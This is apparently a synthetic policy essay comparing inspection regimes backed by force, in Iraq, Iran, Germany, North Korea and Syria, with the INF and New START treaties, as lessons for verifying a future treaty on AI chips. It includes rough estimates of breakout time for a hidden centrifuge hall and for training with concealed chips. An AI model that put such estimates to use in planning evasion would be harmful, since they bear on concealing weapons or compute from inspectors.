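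Iran's conditions for inspections have become harder to meet. In 2025 it mostly discussed procedures, such as the safety of the damaged buildings. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. He also said that Iran had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

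### Did inspectors help the attackers?

Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, an article sympathetic to Tehran. No public evidence shows that he did.

One documented incident made the suspicion worse. On 14 May 2025, after an inspection at Fordow, two inspectors took to Vienna pages describing the plant's interior that they should have left at the site. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and said it regretted the oversight. The United States bombed Fordow less than four weeks later. In August Iran barred the two inspectors. The IAEA replied that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, that nobody had breached confidentiality and that the ban was unjustified.

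The United States had other sources on Fordow and probably did not need a few pages from an inspector's folder. It had publicly exposed the site in 2009 with Britain and France, and the chairman of its Joint Chiefs of Staff said after the strikes that American specialists had studied it for 15 years.

But inspections can help an attacker even without a leak. The IAEA's reports to its member states, which include the United States and Israel, describe how much enriched uranium Iran has and which facilities handle it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and exposure therefore applies even if every inspector is honest.

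The problem is worse after an attack. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, claimed that the request to visit bombed sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat* (2026). The charge is unproven, but the attackers would learn from even an honest inspection of Fordow whether they needed to bomb it again. If inspectors found the uranium in the Isfahan tunnels, they would also identify the country's most valuable target.

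The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Tehran, answers that transparency is the surest protection against attack. That may hold for a country with nothing to hide, but Iran would be hard to persuade. Inspectors had regular access to Natanz and Fordow until the bombing started, and both attacks came while Iran was negotiating with the United States. But Iran had also spent years refusing to explain the undeclared sites, and nobody knows whether full answers would have kept it safe.

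### Did force set the programme back?

There is a case that military force worked. In the four years before June 2025, inspectors measured a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60% and reported it every quarter, but Iran kept enriching despite sanctions and criticism from the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Air strikes then destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to *Asharq Al-Awsat*. Nobody has shown that Iran has made a bomb.

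This is good evidence that Iran can no longer enrich on its former scale. It is weaker evidence about a small secret plant. Suppose that 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium survives, enough for nearly five bombs by the IAEA's yardstick. By the standard formula, enriching 42 kilograms of it to 90% takes about 55 units of enrichment work. If a hidden hall held 174 advanced centrifuges, each doing 5 units a year, it would finish in

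$$\frac{55}{174 \times 5} \times 365 \approx 23 \text{ days}.$$

Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium into metal and build a working weapon. That could take many months, and the strikes killed scientists who might have done the work. But satellites might miss a small centrifuge hall, and the IAEA cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

From January 2016 until July 2019, Iran kept its stock of enriched uranium small under an agreement that gave it relief from sanctions in return, and inspectors checked that it complied. This qualifies the claim that inspections could not stop the programme. After the United States abandoned the agreement, the inspectors could only report what Iran did. Supporters of the withdrawal reply that the main limits would have expired by 2031, and that Iran could then have legally enriched uranium on a large scale. The agreement might only have postponed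 the same crisis, but for several years longer than most estimates of the delay caused by the June strikes.

The best-supported criticism of the strikes is that they left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA could account for nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, and two weeks later it could account for none. The United States now offers $20 million for information about the programme, *Asharq Al-Awsat* reported. Asked about the reward, Grossi said that inspectors provide the best and most credible information.

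It is harder to establish whether force also made Iran want a bomb more. Iran has an obvious reason to want one, since two nuclear-armed countries attacked it twice in nine months but have not attacked North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Some Iranians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in November Araghchi called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line". Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is dead. But Iran is still in the treaty and denies wanting a bomb. A government that had decided to build one in secret would probably deny it too, and without inspectors other countries have little way to tell whether the denial is true.

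The two claims can both be true, because the strikes reduced Iran's capabilities and also left other countries less able to know what remained. The raid on Osirak had a similar effect in Iraq, but Iran already had the uranium for a bomb. Destroying a rival's plants delays the rival only until it can use what survives, and nobody outside Iran can now say how long that will take.

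## Other inspection regimes, with and without armed backing

Inspections in Iraq and Iran ended in war, but two cases are too few to show that armed backing usually fails. Germany in the 1920s, North Korea in 1993–94 and Syria from 2013 also faced force or the threat of it, with more mixed results. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's missiles for years without threatening to bomb a violator.

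### Germany, 1920 to 1927

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. An Inter-Allied Military Control Commission supervised the destruction of surplus weapons and could demand any documents it needed, under clauses reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. Germany paid for the commission. According to TIME's *Momentous Transition*, about 200 Allied officers drove around the country for seven years, inspecting forts, garrisons and dye factories.

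Allied troops held the Rhineland, so the Allies could carry out a threat quickly. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany met their demands on reparations and disarmament. Germany accepted, and within weeks Bavaria began to disband a large civil guard that it had refused to give up.

Actual force worked less well. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. German workers refused to cooperate, and the arms inspections stopped. The German government called off the resistance that September, which TIME described as a gesture to satisfy French honour rather than a real defeat. According to TIME, the Allies gave Germany 30 days in 1924 to accept inspections again and demanded a general inspection lasting three or four months. The magazine reported that Chancellor Wilhelm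 Marx agreed but asked for a month's delay and for the general inventory of weapons to come as late as possible.

German officials also lied about their equipment, saying that flamethrowers were for killing insects and range finders were for measuring the height of clouds, according to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*. The commission complained in 1925 of obstruction, hidden weapons and military training for young people, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). Its final report stayed secret until a Belgian senator published parts of it in 1933. The report described militarised police, new fortifications and hidden arms, according to the press report *Germany’s Obligations*.

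Germany moved some of the most important work abroad. Its pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925, and a front company in the Netherlands designed submarines. The inspectors had no right to visit either country. A government under an AI treaty could similarly train a model on chips in a country that had not signed.

The Allies made more progress by withholding a reward. They had promised to leave the Cologne area in January 1925 but stayed another year because Germany had not finished disarming. The inspectors left on 31 January 1927, after Marshal Ferdinand Foch certified that Germany had complied. *Momentous Transition* says that Foch knew this was untrue, but that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. Some checking continued, and that July the British government told Parliament that military experts were completely satisfied with the dismantling of Germany's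 eastern forts (Hansard, 1927).

Historians disagree about whether the inspections worked. A 1944 study cited in the TribLive column concluded that only a complete and prolonged military occupation could have overcome German concealment. Shuster (2006), in *German Disarmament After World War I*, argues that the inspectors succeeded because they reduced Germany's ability to threaten its neighbours. The secret work left Germany far from ready for a major war. The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. When Hitler announced conscription in 1935, France and Britain had all the evidence they needed but chose not to fight.

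### North Korea, 1993 to 1994

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea might have had kilograms of undeclared plutonium. American satellite photographs also showed two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, its procedure for visiting undeclared sites.

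North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It blamed the demand and a large American and South Korean military exercise that had begun that week. In June the United States gave an assurance that it would not threaten or use force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect.

The crisis returned in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's operating history. The rods contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The United States sought sanctions, and North Korea said sanctions would mean war.

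William Perry, the US defence secretary, ordered a plan to bomb North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon. He and his former assistant Ashton Carter wrote in *Back to the Brink* (2002) that they were confident of destroying the site without spreading radioactive material, but expected a war to follow. North Korea had thousands of guns within range of Seoul. According to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* (1997), the American military estimated that such a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days.

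On 16 June President Clinton was discussing reinforcements with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had told Carter he would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October, North Korea stopped its reactor, its plutonium plant and work on two larger reactors. In return it would get two modern power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The United States also promised a formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

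Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and confirmed the freeze, but they never got the special inspection that the dispute had started over. The agreement postponed it until construction of the new power reactors was well advanced, and nobody finished them. It is hard to tell how much the threat of force contributed, because North Korea received the threat, the offer and a visitor who gave it a way to save face in the same few weeks.

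The freeze collapsed in 2002. The United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. After American troops invaded Iraq the following spring, North Korea's foreign ministry said the war showed that disarming through inspections leads to an attack rather than preventing one. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

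### Syria, 2013 to 2026

On 21 August 2013, sarin rockets killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. President Barack Obama had warned Syria a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". CBS News' *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says* reports that the United States then threatened missile strikes and Syria agreed to surrender its arsenal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September.

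The last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014). A month later the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention's inspections, announced that all 1,300 tonnes removed had reached destruction facilities abroad (OPCW (2014)). Syria had also destroyed its declared munitions and production equipment during its civil war.

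*Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Quillen, 2026) reviews a 2025 book by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf that tries to explain why Syria gave in on chemical weapons and so little else. The book argues that President Bashar al-Assad cared above all about staying in power, and feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an American air strike. The United States had called for his removal, so it could hardly promise that he would survive if he disarmed. Russia could, and its backing made him confident enough to hand over the chemicals. Assad also remembered that NATO had helped overthrow Gaddafi after Libya disarmed.

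The article *Dictators and Deterrence* argues that the United States had used up its credibility by 2013, and that events inside Syria probably explain the pledge better than American threats do. Quillen objects that the book's three factors (credibility, assurance and motive) can be combined to explain almost any outcome. He also asks why Assad did not use chemical weapons in late 2024, when rebels were closing in on the capital and his rule was in the greatest danger.

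In 2014 the head of the OPCW warned that he could not say Syria had no chemical weapons left. Syrian forces went on using chlorine, usually with little foreign response, and in April 2017 they dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun. In response, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, after a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma, American, British and French missiles hit three sites. One was the Barzah research centre, where OPCW inspectors had found no sign of forbidden work a few months earlier. The three governments may have known something that the inspectors did not, but another government could still conclude that passing an inspection gives little protection. Assad had stopped using chemical weapons by about 2020, but by then he also seemed to have won the war, so it is unclear how much the strikes deterred him.

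Inspectors learned much more after Assad's fall in December 2024. In September 2025, the United Nations reported that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme (*Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*), in addition to the 26 already known (Army Times, *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*, 2026). In May 2026, searchers found more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin (The New Arab, *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*). In August, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*). In early November, they identified suspected production or weapons equipment (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical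 weapons from ousted regime*).

The new government made this possible by cooperating. By June it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Military force hindered the inspectors. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from radicals. In March 2026 the OPCW evacuated its team because of the war on Iran, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Syria's ambassador told the Security Council in September that Israeli attacks had at times completely halted the work and led to cancelled visits, according to the UN transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

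Coercion removed most of Syria's arsenal, but the small remainder mattered a great deal. If a government hid 1% of a 1,300-tonne stock and each bomb held 300 kilograms, it could fill 43 bombs. The same share of 4 million AI chips would be 40,000. At the speeds assumed earlier, these chips would take about 19 months to complete a training run of $10^{27}$ operations.

### Missile inspections between equals

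In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every lorry that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah run by the company Hercules.

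The two sides took disputes to a joint commission rather than threatening to bomb a violator, and each could stop complying if the other stopped. In 1990, for example, they argued over how the Americans should operate an X-ray machine at the Votkinsk gate, and negotiated a procedure.

The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, though the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then the treaty no longer gave American inspectors the right to check. The United States complained for years, imposed sanctions on Russian companies involved in the missile, and left the treaty in 2019. It also left because it wanted to be free to match China, which was never subject to the ban and had many missiles of this kind.

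New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. They also exchanged 1,800 notifications, for instance when a heavy bomber left its home country for more than a day. The host could cover the warheads on a missile, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

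The two governments suspended the visits in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. The United States responded in January 2023 by accusing Russia of breaching the treaty, its first such accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). The following month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He accused Western countries of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and said it was absurd to let Americans inspect those bases. These inspections had no armed backing, but they raised the same fear as the ones in Iraq and Iran, that information from inspectors would help an enemy choose targets.

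Washington answered by withholding its own data and keeping Russian inspectors out. It detected no large breach of the limits, but for three years it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reported that the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over that limit during parts of 2024. Steven Pifer, an American arms control specialist quoted in Kelemen (2023), had warned that a long gap in inspections would make cheating harder to deter.

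The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year without verification, but President Trump apparently never replied formally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused government may not refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host can keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, while the inspectors watch the exits. It may also cover sensitive equipment before they enter.

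No OPCW member is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that members are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally, as Syria had in Russia. The accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. When Britain accused Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in 2018, it asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

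An unused right may still deter cheating, because a government can't be sure that it will stay unused. After almost thirty years without use, though, a government that wants to cheat might reasonably expect it to stay unused. The consensus rule in MIRI's agreement would make such a right even harder to use.

The rest of the Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved a lot by consent. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, most of it Russian and American. The Skripal poisoning suggests that Russia had not declared everything.

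### The cases side by side

| Case | Who could use force | Was force used? | Effect on access | Effect on compliance | How the target read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920–27 | France, Belgium, Britain | Yes, in the Ruhr, over reparations | Threats helped, but the occupation stopped inspections | Largely disarmed, with secret work at home and abroad | A humiliation to resist and outlast |
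| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Mainly the United States and Britain | Yes, air strikes and then invasion | Threats opened sites, but the 1998 strikes kept inspectors out for four years | Gave up its weapons but hid evidence | Compliance would not end the pressure |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | United States | No | Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon but never saw the waste sites | Froze plutonium production for eight years | Preparation for war |
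| Syria, 2013–24 | United States, Britain, France | Yes, in 2017 and 2018 | Admitted inspectors but never gave a full account | Gave up 1,300 tonnes, then used chemical weapons again | A smaller danger than losing the civil war |
| Iran, 2003–26 | United States, Israel | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | Inspectors now reach only Bushehr | Lost its known enrichment plants, but nobody can account for its uranium | A reason to refuse inspections |
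| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | Both, but neither threatened it | No | Resident inspectors for 13 years | 2,692 missiles destroyed, then an alleged Russian violation | Equal duties on both sides |
| New START, 2011–26 | Both, but neither threatened it | No | Up to 18 visits a year each until 2020 | Limits roughly kept | By 2023, Russia saw inspections as help to an enemy |
| Challenge inspections, since 1997 | The right to inspect includes no right to attack | No | No known request | Unknown | No case to judge from |

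In the coerced countries, threats helped inspectors more than attacks did. Threats helped to open sites in Germany, Iraq and Syria. Inspectors lost access when France entered the Ruhr, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, and when Israel and the United States bombed Iran. But governments usually attack after threats have failed, so the countries they attack are the most stubborn ones, and some of these might have shut inspectors out anyway.

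The INF Treaty and New START also look better than most of the coercive cases partly because both sides wanted them, so the comparison could be very misleading. For example, a cooperative government might comply 90% of the time without any threat and a hostile one 20% of the time, with a threat raising either rate by 10 percentage points. If coalitions threaten only hostile governments, an observer will see 30% compliance with threats and 90% without, and threats will appear to reduce compliance even though they increase it.

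The bias can also make threats look more effective than they would be against China or the United States, because coalitions prefer to threaten countries that cannot hit back hard. The American plan to bomb Yongbyon is the closest of these cases to an exception. The United States was far stronger than North Korea, but it expected terrible losses and settled for less than it had demanded.

There are also very few cases. If three of the five coerced countries count as partial successes, the success rate is 60%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. That interval assumes a random sample of independent cases. These five were not randomly sampled, and they are not independent, since North Korea drew lessons from Iraq, and Assad from Libya.

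No inspected country in the table was a nuclear-armed great power under threat of attack. The Soviet Union and Russia were great powers but faced no such threat. North Korea may have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two but had never tested one. China has never joined an agreement limiting its long-range nuclear weapons, as NTI points out, so it has no experience of inspections like those under New START.

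### How AI chips differ

Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, so an inspector who finds a sarin bomb has found a violation. An inspector who finds declared chips learns much less, because chips have both civilian and military uses, the dual-use problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Attacking data centres can also deprive civilians of services they use, which destroying a store of nerve gas does not. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, banking apps stopped working across the region.

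Private companies own most AI chips, but inspectors have worked at private sites before. OPCW inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants, and Soviet inspectors lived beside the Hercules plant. However, the governments of Germany, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran ran or directed the weapons programmes that inspectors were looking for. An AI company might instead break a treaty without its government's knowledge, and an air strike would then punish a country whose police could have shut the site down.

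Companies could also gain from inspections. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use the chips could replace some of these restrictions. Access to chips might then be a reward for compliance, as fuel oil was for North Korea.

Chips are also easier to move than missiles. The American inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for an object about 16 metres long. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so one 20-tonne lorry could carry more than 1,000 chips.

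The pace of AI development may be the largest difference. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspectors' rules from 1997 still largely work, because the weapons have hardly changed. Past disputes also moved slowly. In the North Korean crisis, 20 months passed between the demand for a special inspection and the Agreed Framework. Syria disarmed unusually quickly, but it still took nine months from joining the convention to ship out its last declared chemicals. Operators can switch chips off in a day once a government agrees. But a government with 100,000 chips could finish the dangerous training run in the earlier example in under eight months, while talks were still going on.
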